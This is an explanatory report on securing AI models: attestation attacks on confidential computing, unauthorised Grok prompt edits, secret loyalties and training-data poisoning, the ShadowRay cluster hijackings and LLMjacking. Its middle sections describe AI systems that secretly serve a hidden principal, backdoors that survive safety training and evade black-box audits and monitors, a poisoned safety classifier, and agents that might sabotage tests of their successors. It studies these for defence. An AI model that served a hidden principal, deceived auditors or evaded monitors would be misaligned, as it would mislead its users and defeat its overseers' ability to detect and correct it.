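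Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published its paper with Anthropic in June 2025. In an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic described a version it was exploring for Claude and said the work was at an early stage.

The GPU or other AI chip is the main difficulty because it is separate from the server's main processor and must also handle the decrypted weights. Nvidia's H100 has a protected area of its own. Some other AI chips don't, so Anthropic proposed a small program, called a loader, that runs in a separate virtual machine. Only the loader can decrypt the weights and pass them to the AI chip. It accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and that Anthropic's build system has signed. The rest of the software stays outside, where engineers can change it often without endangering the weights.

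Much of the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers ways such a system could fail. If the keyserver belongs to the developer's ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can change a policy to let themselves decrypt the weights. If the keyserver still accepts an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. An attacker could also break into the computer that builds the loader and add malicious code before the loader is measured. The hash would still match, because it was computed with the malicious code included. Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but doesn't show whether it should have been approved.

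In one early test of an unaudited prototype, the protection added just under 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) by Hazy Research, a Stanford group. The AI company Cohere now offers encrypted hosting that should hide customers' prompts even from the operator of the machines, according to its *Security Model*. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch something similar by mid-2027.

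Confidential computing could also protect safeguards. Anthropic suggested that a future loader might run only requests signed by a safety classifier. An intruder could then no longer bypass the classifier by sending requests straight to the model server.

Anthropic acknowledged one gap in the design. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, so for the time being the company would rely on its cloud providers to keep intruders away from the machines.

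### TEE.fail

Four months later, *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, showed how much depends on those providers. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data that passed between them. They built it for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, which made the threat easier to dismiss.

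The device relies on the processors encrypting memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees the same encrypted text twice in one place knows that the data was the same both times. With enough of these matches and some knowledge of what the program does, the observer can work out a secret that the program is using, even though the device cannot decrypt anything.

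The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The server's owner already has both kinds of access, and is one of the people confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

On a fully updated Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating, the team extracted a key that the processor uses to authenticate its attestations. With the key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software on any computer, and Intel's own verification method would accept it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted data from software attacks.

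Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check without having to break the GPU's own protection. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, and the forged Intel attestation made the combination look convincing. They tested this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, and both passed the check while running with no protection.

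Researchers demonstrated these attacks on laboratory machines and test systems, though some of the services they examined handle real money on blockchains. The demonstrations show that someone with access to a server could carry out such an attack cheaply, but they do not show whether anyone has done so.

### What a forged attestation gives an attacker

An attacker who reads the memory of one protected server gets whatever that server holds. If the attacker extracts the server's attestation key, they can make an unprotected computer look like a protected server, and the developer's keyserver will send them the key that decrypts the model weights. They don't need to break into the developer's network.

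Giving each Intel processor its own attestation key does little to limit the damage from a leak, as Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains. In principle, one leak should affect only one machine, but a keyserver can't detect from an attestation whether the key behind it has leaked. It can reject a leaked key only if someone has reported the leak, which a thief won't do.

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 servers from several companies, and a technician at one of those companies extracts the key from a single machine. If the keyserver accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, the technician can run a fake server at home, however secure the other 4,999 machines are.

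He also needs the encrypted weights and a connection to the keyserver. The weights may be easier to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a developer can keep the encrypted file in less secure storage, since nobody can read it without the key. They also warn that a thief might copy the file and wait, for years if necessary, until he can get the key. Limiting outgoing bandwidth from the model servers wouldn't stop someone who had copied the file from somewhere else, and the key is short enough to pass through any limit that lets a chatbot answer questions.

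A forged attestation can also deceive the model's users. A hospital might send patient records to a service only because it trusts an attestation that nobody else can read them. A news organisation might use an attestation to check that nobody has altered the model it relies on. With a forged attestation, the operator could alter the model and still pass this check.

Before TEE.fail appeared, Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed forged attestations among the risks of their design. They treated the theft of a signing key as a fault in the hardware or cloud service the design relies on. A developer can't fix such a fault with better software.

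### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail was the last of three such attacks published within a month. The other two work on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC |
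| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Observes encrypted data | Redirects access to memory | Observes encrypted data |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which makes them more suitable for running a large model.

WireTap came from largely the same team as TEE.fail and also extracted an attestation key, as SecurityWeek reported. Battering RAM is cheaper and more intrusive. Its device interferes with the signals between processor and memory, so an attacker can change protected data as well as read it. That could help someone tamper with a model unnoticed. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and names maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers.

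The two methods call for different defences. Some newer Intel processors can check whether data in memory has changed, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This check doesn't help against a device that only reads the data, and TEE.fail worked on a processor generation that has the feature.

BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the Battering RAM researchers, needed only $10 worth of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD blocked it with updates, but they can't do the same for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

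### The makers' reply

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for the same reason.

This is fair as a statement about the product. Both companies had described the limit in technical papers years before, and they had a practical reason for it. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up some of the protection to support that much memory.

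The reply is less satisfactory for the people who use these products, because cloud companies offer confidential computing as a way to protect data even from themselves, and a cloud company always has physical access to its own servers. How much this matters depends on where the servers are.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable in a developer's own data centre. The developer controls the locks and guards, and uses the protected area mainly to stop intruders who come in over the network. TEE.fail doesn't help those intruders, because it requires physical access to the server.

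A developer who uses a large cloud company's data centre relies on that company's physical security. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual compares the big providers and argues that their physical security is substantial. An intruder would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, install it on a live server and retrieve the results, and several people might notice. But the attack takes only about 15 minutes, so a bribed technician might need just one quiet shift. A smaller hosting company probably has fewer guards and fewer people around to notice an attack.

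A data centre in another country is the hardest case, because the host government can order the operator to admit government technicians, who would face none of the obstacles that would delay a thief. The Ritual engineer thinks legal pressure would usually be quieter than a physical attack, and points out that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which typically forbid the recipient to tell the customer. These letters show that a cloud company can be forced to act against a customer in secret, but they are demands for records, so they aren't evidence that any government has tampered with a protected server.

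RAND had recommended confidential computing for models that need protection from state-sponsored groups, but only if the protected area also resists physical attack. Intel and AMD themselves say the affected processors don't meet that condition. A developer that relies on an attestation when it puts its best model in a foreign data centre is trusting the operator and the host government, regardless of the contract.

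### Fixes since the attacks

The lasting remedy is memory encryption that never produces the same ciphertext twice. Engineers know how to do this for small amounts of memory, but doing it for a terabyte at an acceptable speed is still a research problem. Even when someone solves it, owners will have to buy new processors.

In the meantime, a keyserver can require more than proof that a processor is genuine. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings, or proof that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. In the example of the 5,000 rented servers, the technician could then impersonate only the machine whose key he extracted. A second request from that machine, or one from an unfamiliar network, should raise an alarm.

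Whether a developer can get such proof depends on the cloud provider. When the Ritual engineer compared providers in 2026, attestations from Microsoft's and Amazon's services carried the operator's signature. Those from Google's ordinary protected virtual machines did not, and the engineer said anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on the problem.

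Intel has designed Platform Ownership Endorsement, a standard way for any hosting company to sign for the processors it controls, but had not released the tools for it when the engineer wrote. AMD had announced no equivalent. A group of blockchain companies has started a register called Proof of Cloud, for which people check in person that a processor is where its operator says it is.

All these measures establish who holds the machine. They would have stopped the fake server at home, but they don't show whether the holder's employees have tampered with a server in the right building. A developer should therefore also record every release of the key that decrypts the weights. For its most dangerous models, it should follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion of keeping the keyserver offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

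Researchers continue to find weaknesses. In September 2026 The Hacker News reported DDRop, a new attack that breaks both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Recovering a model from a chip's emissions

An attacker with physical access might also learn about a model through side channels, such as a chip's power use and radio emissions, without touching the memory. The published experiments involve small devices, so they mostly support RAND's low scores for this method.

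*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) measured the electromagnetic emissions of two simple microcontrollers, the type of chip found in household appliances, and recovered the number of layers and neurons in small neural networks, as well as the weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues) later recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. On Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices, *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues) recovered the design of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, but not the weights.

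Encrypted memory can leak in a similar way. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. TEE.fail uses the same type of weakness.

Companies that sell cameras containing a valuable model should take these results seriously, because any customer can examine the device in a laboratory. None of the results comes close to showing an attack on a frontier model, whose weights are spread across many GPUs running at once in a noisy data center. An attacker close enough to the servers to try this would do better to target the encryption key.

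## Unauthorised changes to a model's instructions and training

An employee with the right permissions can change a model without breaking a processor's encryption or flipping bits in its memory. The system prompt is the easiest thing to change because it is ordinary text, and an edit can reach every user at once. The clearest public examples involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

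### Grok's altered prompts

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" had made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

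Users could find the instruction because xAI left Grok's prompts open to inspection. However, The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt also contained an instruction not to show it to users. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that IT-Online quoted, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got around the company's existing review process for such edits. xAI did not name the person.

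The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to add checks that would stop employees from changing them without review. It also said a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Later events only partly support these promises. xAI did publish the prompts. But Grok also questioned the accepted Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the 14 May edit was the cause. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the language model, but did not describe the update as unauthorised. Checks on who may edit a prompt don't help much if the company itself approves a bad change.

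xAI provided both explanations for the earlier edits, and it had a reason to blame a single employee. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that people have asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddle with its answers for political reasons. From the outside, a rogue employee's edit looks the same as one management ordered. Users caught these two edits because the first was visible in the prompt and the second made the chatbot behave absurdly. A slight bias in its mortgage advice might have gone unnoticed for months.

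### A loyalty hidden in the weights

A change made during training can be much harder to find than a change to the system prompt, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a prompt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models that advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, the "principal", without the operators, auditors or users knowing. This counts as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose.

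*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research institute Forethought's summary of the paper, sorts these loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. They range from an ordinary backdoor, where a model gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase, to a model that judges for itself in every conversation how best to help its principal.

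Kwon and colleagues also mention that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty to that individual, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone intended it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) argues that secret loyalties in AI systems could help a small group seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over much of their work, plotters need the systems to obey instead, and insiders at an AI company might be able to arrange that in advance. Davidson, who works at Forethought, discussed the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

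For this to work, somebody first has to get write access (the ability to change a widely used model or its training) and plant the loyalty. The loyalty then has to stay hidden during testing. Governments or armed forces have to adopt the model for important work, and the model has to act for the plotters at the chosen moment.

### Planting a loyalty

Many insiders can do harm without stealing anything, because changing models is their job. An outsider can try data poisoning, which means adding harmful documents to the text a model learns from. Much of that text comes from the public web.

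In October 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test so far of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The poisoned documents were designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a backdoor that is harmless in itself and easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

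For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model would take more documents because it trains on more text. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger model is no harder to poison, and its developer has more text to search for them.

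This is good evidence about simple backdoors but much weaker evidence about loyalties. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When they planted a different harmless backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The largest model they trained from scratch was only about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

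A loyalty appears to be much harder to plant than a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to be loyal to one politician. In certain narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf. A simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. Even then, it appeared in only about 70% of the conversations meant to set it off. An outsider could put 250 documents on the web, but getting tens of thousands of tailored conversations into a company's own training data would probably take an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access.

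There is a reported case of poisoning outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) says that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's refusals. The paper treats this as proof that such attacks are already happening. Its source, however, is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the person who says he did it. Even if he is right, he made the model easier to jailbreak and did not make it loyal to anyone.

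An insider may also have fewer colleagues watching him than before, because AI agents now do much of the work of building new models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from Anthropic's published figures how much of the agents' activity people check. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or 0.1–0.2% of the total, and staff read about 50. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which staff read at most one in a million. This fraction somewhat exaggerates the problem, since staff read transcripts that the monitors and other AI tools have already picked out as suspicious. But so little human review means that a poisoned dataset could reach a training run without a person having looked at it.

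### Keeping it hidden

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment tested whether auditors could detect the loyalty by talking to a model, without access to its weights. They tried five techniques, including asking the model directly, and varied how much the auditor knew. The techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties. Knowing the circumstances that triggered it didn't help either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in about 5 of 30 attempts (17%) on one model.

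An automated auditor called Petri did little better. Its scores began to separate some of the altered models from unaltered ones only when it was told both the politician and the circumstances. Even then, an unaltered small model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations, more often than its altered version.

Earlier studies, which Lamerton and Roger summarise, had more mixed results. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against its own bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group gave models hidden objectives and another tried to find them. Direct questioning failed under realistic conditions, but auditors who examined the models' internal workings could recover some objectives. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoors like Hubinger's with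 fairly simple measurements of a model's internal signals.

An unauthorised change looks easy to hide from an auditor who can only chat with the model, but it is unclear whether it could be hidden from one who can inspect the model's internals. Developers' own tests aren't a safe substitute for an audit. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

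### Adoption and activation

Governments are adopting AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later.

These figures show that AI is widely used in government, but they give little indication of how much authority it has. A model that drafts memos or helps to plan deliveries can't order troops onto the streets. It could mislead the people who do, for example by leaving a warning out of an intelligence summary, but those people can still refuse an order. The coup argument is much stronger for a future in which armed forces let AI systems control weapons, communications or logistics with few people involved. The plotters would also have an easier task if every branch of the government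 used the same model.

Plotters would find it hard to make sure the loyalty activates when needed, because they can't rehearse a coup in the real world. They have to trust the model to recognise the moment and act correctly in a situation it has never encountered. Lamerton and Roger's models were unreliable outside the kind of conversation they were trained on. When they trained three further models on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, Petri detected the loyal behaviour in only 3 of 300 conversations with them. A loyalty that shows up so rarely is harder to find, but it is also a poor basis for a coup. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make it more dependable.

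A model that only responds to a phrase may be too crude to help plotters seize power. One that can plan for its principal needs abilities that Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack, though they expect that models may develop them in the near future. A model capable of helping the plotters seize power might not hand that power over to them, and if they had planned to use the model in place of people, they would have few people left to help control it.

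A backdoor could do serious harm even if the model never plans anything or takes command of anyone. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular American coding model so that it writes subtle security flaws into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Nobody notices for nine months, and afterwards nobody can tell which software is safe. The model only has to make more mistakes than usual in a job that companies already give to AI. Such an attack seems a more realistic danger for the next few years than a coup, although a coup would be harder to reverse.

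The argument may become stronger if AI agents take over more of AI research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch them. A secretly loyal agent could presumably do the same for whoever it serves. The insider would then need access to only one generation of models. For now, according to public sources that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed, people set the main research directions and decide whether to release a model.

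### Approval by two people

The simplest defence is to prevent anyone from changing a prompt, a dataset or a training program alone. By xAI's account, this would have prevented the February edit to Grok. The May edit shows that the rule has to be built into the software, which should reject any change, even an administrator's, that lacks a second person's signature.

Two people can still conspire, and a chief executive can tell both of them to sign. This is a serious weakness because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count secret loyalties to the leaders of powerful institutions among their main worries. A company could require one signature to come from somebody who doesn't answer to the same boss, such as a security officer who reports to the board.

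Approval also gives little protection if the reviewer doesn't understand the change. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams may accept code they don't fully understand. As AI agents write more code, reviewers have to choose between approving it without reading it and passing the review to another AI system. A company might do better to reserve human approval for the few changes that matter most, including those to the system prompt, the final training data and the release of a new model.

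### Signed training records

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. If a developer signs a checksum of every dataset, along with the training code and the names of the people who approved it, an investigator can later confirm that nobody swapped a file. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the developer can also find every model trained on it.

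However, a signature doesn't make the data clean. If somebody poisons a public web page before the developer copies it, the record will accurately list the poisoned page, so someone still has to check the contents.

Lamerton and Roger tested whether an AI monitor could do this. They had it rate 100 random conversations from each of three training sets, in which between 3% and 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. In the most heavily poisoned set, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest concern rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the next set and 1 of 3 in the last. This is encouraging for a set of that size, because one true alarm is enough to start an investigation.

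This kind of check would be much harder for the text that a model learns from at the start of its training. In each of the three tests, the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2% of the sample. If the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set were as long on average as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them. A monitor with the same error rate would raise around 3 million false alarms while searching for 250 poisoned documents. Web pages aren't conversations and the sample was tiny, so the real number could be very different, but staff could not read even a hundredth as many alarms. Other research suggests that attackers can make poisoned data look harmless to a monitor.

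### Published prompts

Publishing a system prompt takes little effort and lets thousands of people check it for unauthorised changes. The February edit to Grok lasted only a short time because users could see it. Users can often extract prompts that companies don't publish, which weakens the objection that publication helps people write jailbreaks.

The more serious objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the company is running the prompt it published. Attestation could in principle prove that it is, if the hardware measured the prompt along with the software, but TEE.fail showed that a server's operator can forge an attestation. Publishing the prompt also wouldn't reveal a loyalty trained into the model's weights.

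### Independent audits

Outside auditors are useful mainly because they don't work for the people who might have planted the loyalty. The evidence suggests that they need access to the weights and the training data, since talking to the model reveals so little. Developers can fairly object that every outsider with access to the weights is another person who could leak them, and RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with access. Auditors could work under supervision on the developer's machines, although this gives the developer some control over what they see.

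An auditor who can only talk to the model could test suspected principals one by one. Testing 100 principals in 100 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical. But if each conversation cost $5, the search would cost $1 million, which a government might well pay for a model that its armed forces depend on. The main difficulty is that the auditor has to think of the right circumstances to test.

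Examining the weights also has limits. Every capable model knows a great deal about famous politicians, and an auditor has to distinguish that knowledge from allegiance. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a narrow loyalty may also leave fewer traces than a broad one. An audit covers only the version the auditor saw, so the operator has to use a checksum to confirm that the same weights are running afterwards.

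If a loyal model passes its audit, monitoring it while it works could still restrict it to small, subtle actions. But somebody who can tamper with the model's training may be able to tamper with the monitor's too. The agenda cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. A government would therefore be wise to buy its model and its monitor from different companies, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

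## Criminal hijacking of AI servers and accounts

Most of the criminals known to have broken into AI servers wanted free computing power, a simpler goal than planting a hidden loyalty in a model, which takes skill and patience. The largest known campaigns exploited Ray, a free program that spreads AI work over many machines. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

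A user sends Ray a program, and Ray runs it on a group of connected machines, called a cluster. For years, Ray didn't check who was sending the program, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run whatever they liked on the cluster. This was convenient inside a closed company network, but it gave strangers much the same power as the owner when a cluster was connected to the internet. Attackers didn't need an ordinary user account, unlike in the laboratory takeovers through a GPU's memory.

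### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, reported that criminals were exploiting this weakness, which it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of hijacked clusters, including some owned by medical companies and universities. The oldest trace of an attack was from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public.

Most of the clusters already contained programs for mining cryptocurrency or controlling the machines remotely. Miners earn digital coins by doing calculations, so attackers can turn stolen computing time directly into money. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 members in a shared mining pool. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars, but the owners' losses were probably far smaller, since the estimate covers what the attackers might have controlled.

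The machines also held passwords and access keys for other services:

| Found on hijacked machines | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Database passwords | Download customer data, or encrypt it and demand a ransom |
| Keys to other servers | Move to more machines |
| OpenAI tokens | Use OpenAI's models at the owner's expense |
| Hugging Face tokens | Read private models, or replace them with altered ones |
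| Stripe tokens | Drain payment accounts |
| Slack tokens | Read and send company messages |

The Hugging Face tokens are the most worrying for AI security, because attackers could use them to alter a model, and everyone who then downloaded it would get the altered version. But Oligo mostly showed what the attackers could have taken. It found records of them copying scrambled passwords, but no proof that they had stolen or altered a model.

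### ShadowRay 2.0

*ShadowRay 2.0*, a report by Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), describes a second campaign by different attackers that may have begun in September 2024. By November 2025, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to over 200,000, or 230,000 by another count in the report. Some were honeypots, decoys meant to attract attackers, and the researchers did not say how many of the rest had been hijacked.

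The new group also mined cryptocurrency but hid more carefully. Its programs used about 60% of a machine's processors, copied the names of ordinary system processes and kept their GPU use off Ray's control page. They also shut down rival gangs' mining programs. Hijacked clusters searched for other exposed clusters, so the campaign spread by itself. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the attack code, based on its comments and structure. This is plausible but hard to prove.

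The attackers also stole the login for a company's production database and used some clusters to try to overload websites. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets, the product of several years' work. An intruder with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy that in 32 minutes. As in the first campaign, the evidence shows that the attackers could reach the models, but not that they took them.

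One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. That is roughly $3,000 per machine, or 34 cents an hour, about a tenth of the hourly price Lumelsky and Elbaz give for a single A100 GPU. Most of the machines must therefore have been ordinary servers, which can mine some currencies but are poorly suited to running a frontier model. However, the attackers also looked for clusters with A100s, which a gang with a stolen model could use to run it at somebody else's expense.

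Taking down the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. GitLab, the code-sharing site where they distributed their programs, removed their account on 5 November. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

Nearly all the figures for both campaigns come from Oligo, which has a commercial interest in the threat. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, cites Oligo as its source. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classifies the first campaign as an AI incident but relies on press reports.

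The closest thing to official confirmation came on 17 August 2026, when CISA added a Ray flaw to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, accepted that the listing was accurate. However, this flaw was different from the one the ShadowRay gangs used. It let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's own computer. The listing confirms that attackers target Ray, but it does not show how many clusters the ShadowRay gangs hijacked.

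### Vulnerability or misconfiguration?

Anyscale disputed that ShadowRay was a flaw in its software. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company wrote that the lack of authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run code that users send it, and Anyscale had told them to keep their clusters off the internet. The company also feared that built-in authentication would give users false confidence and make them careless about their networks, but it promised to add it later.

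After Oligo's first report, Anyscale called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool for finding exposed ones. It said the clusters it hosted for customers already had authentication and were not affected.

Oligo Security objected that many security scanners ignore flaws marked as disputed, so owners might never receive a warning. Ray's deployment guide also encouraged a setting that made the control page accept connections from any network, so a user who followed the guide could expose a cluster without realising it.

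NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the flaw's entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, still marks it as disputed. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck tried to register Ray's insecure default setting as a separate vulnerability. NIST's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the new entry was withdrawn six days later, partly because the setting didn't count as a vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. This gives a software company considerable power to keep a known danger out of the catalogue by calling it the user's responsibility.

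Anyscale added authentication to Ray anyway. On 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray could now require a token, a shared secret that it checks with every request. Saglam called this "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Token authentication was still optional in August 2026. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 for all clusters.

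More than 200,000 servers were exposed, which is too many to blame on misconfiguration alone. The default was clearly part of the problem, and Anyscale could have changed it two years earlier.

### LLMjacking

The OpenAI tokens on the hijacked Ray machines could have been used for LLMjacking, which means running a large language model through someone else's account and leaving the owner with the bill. Oligo Security reported the tokens to OpenAI but did not say that anyone had used them.

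The security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024, after it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to check which models they could reach. Sysdig thought they planned to sell the access. It calculated that a thief who used an account to its limits could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day. This is a worst-case estimate, and a spending cap would stop the charges well before that point.

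The clearest court case is a civil suit that Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group had used keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited material. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

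A stolen key undermines account checks because the thief looks like a legitimate customer to the provider, though, like a jailbreak, it doesn't give low-level access. If the key belongs to a security company that the provider has approved for hacking work, the thief may also face fewer restrictions. Providers can limit the damage by making keys expire quickly and tying them to a customer's own network.

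### Access to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the most sensitive model that outsiders are known to have used without permission. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, because it was so good at hacking. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using it since the day of the announcement. The group belonged to a private Discord chat channel for tracking unreleased AI models. According to *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*, its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access to the model.

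One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that hackers had stolen information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models, and that the group used it to guess the model's online address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor had been hacked through LiteLLM, another company's open-source tool.

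Anthropic has confirmed much less. According to *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments and had detected no breach beyond that environment. Its statement doesn't support Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the breach might have exposed other Anthropic models too.

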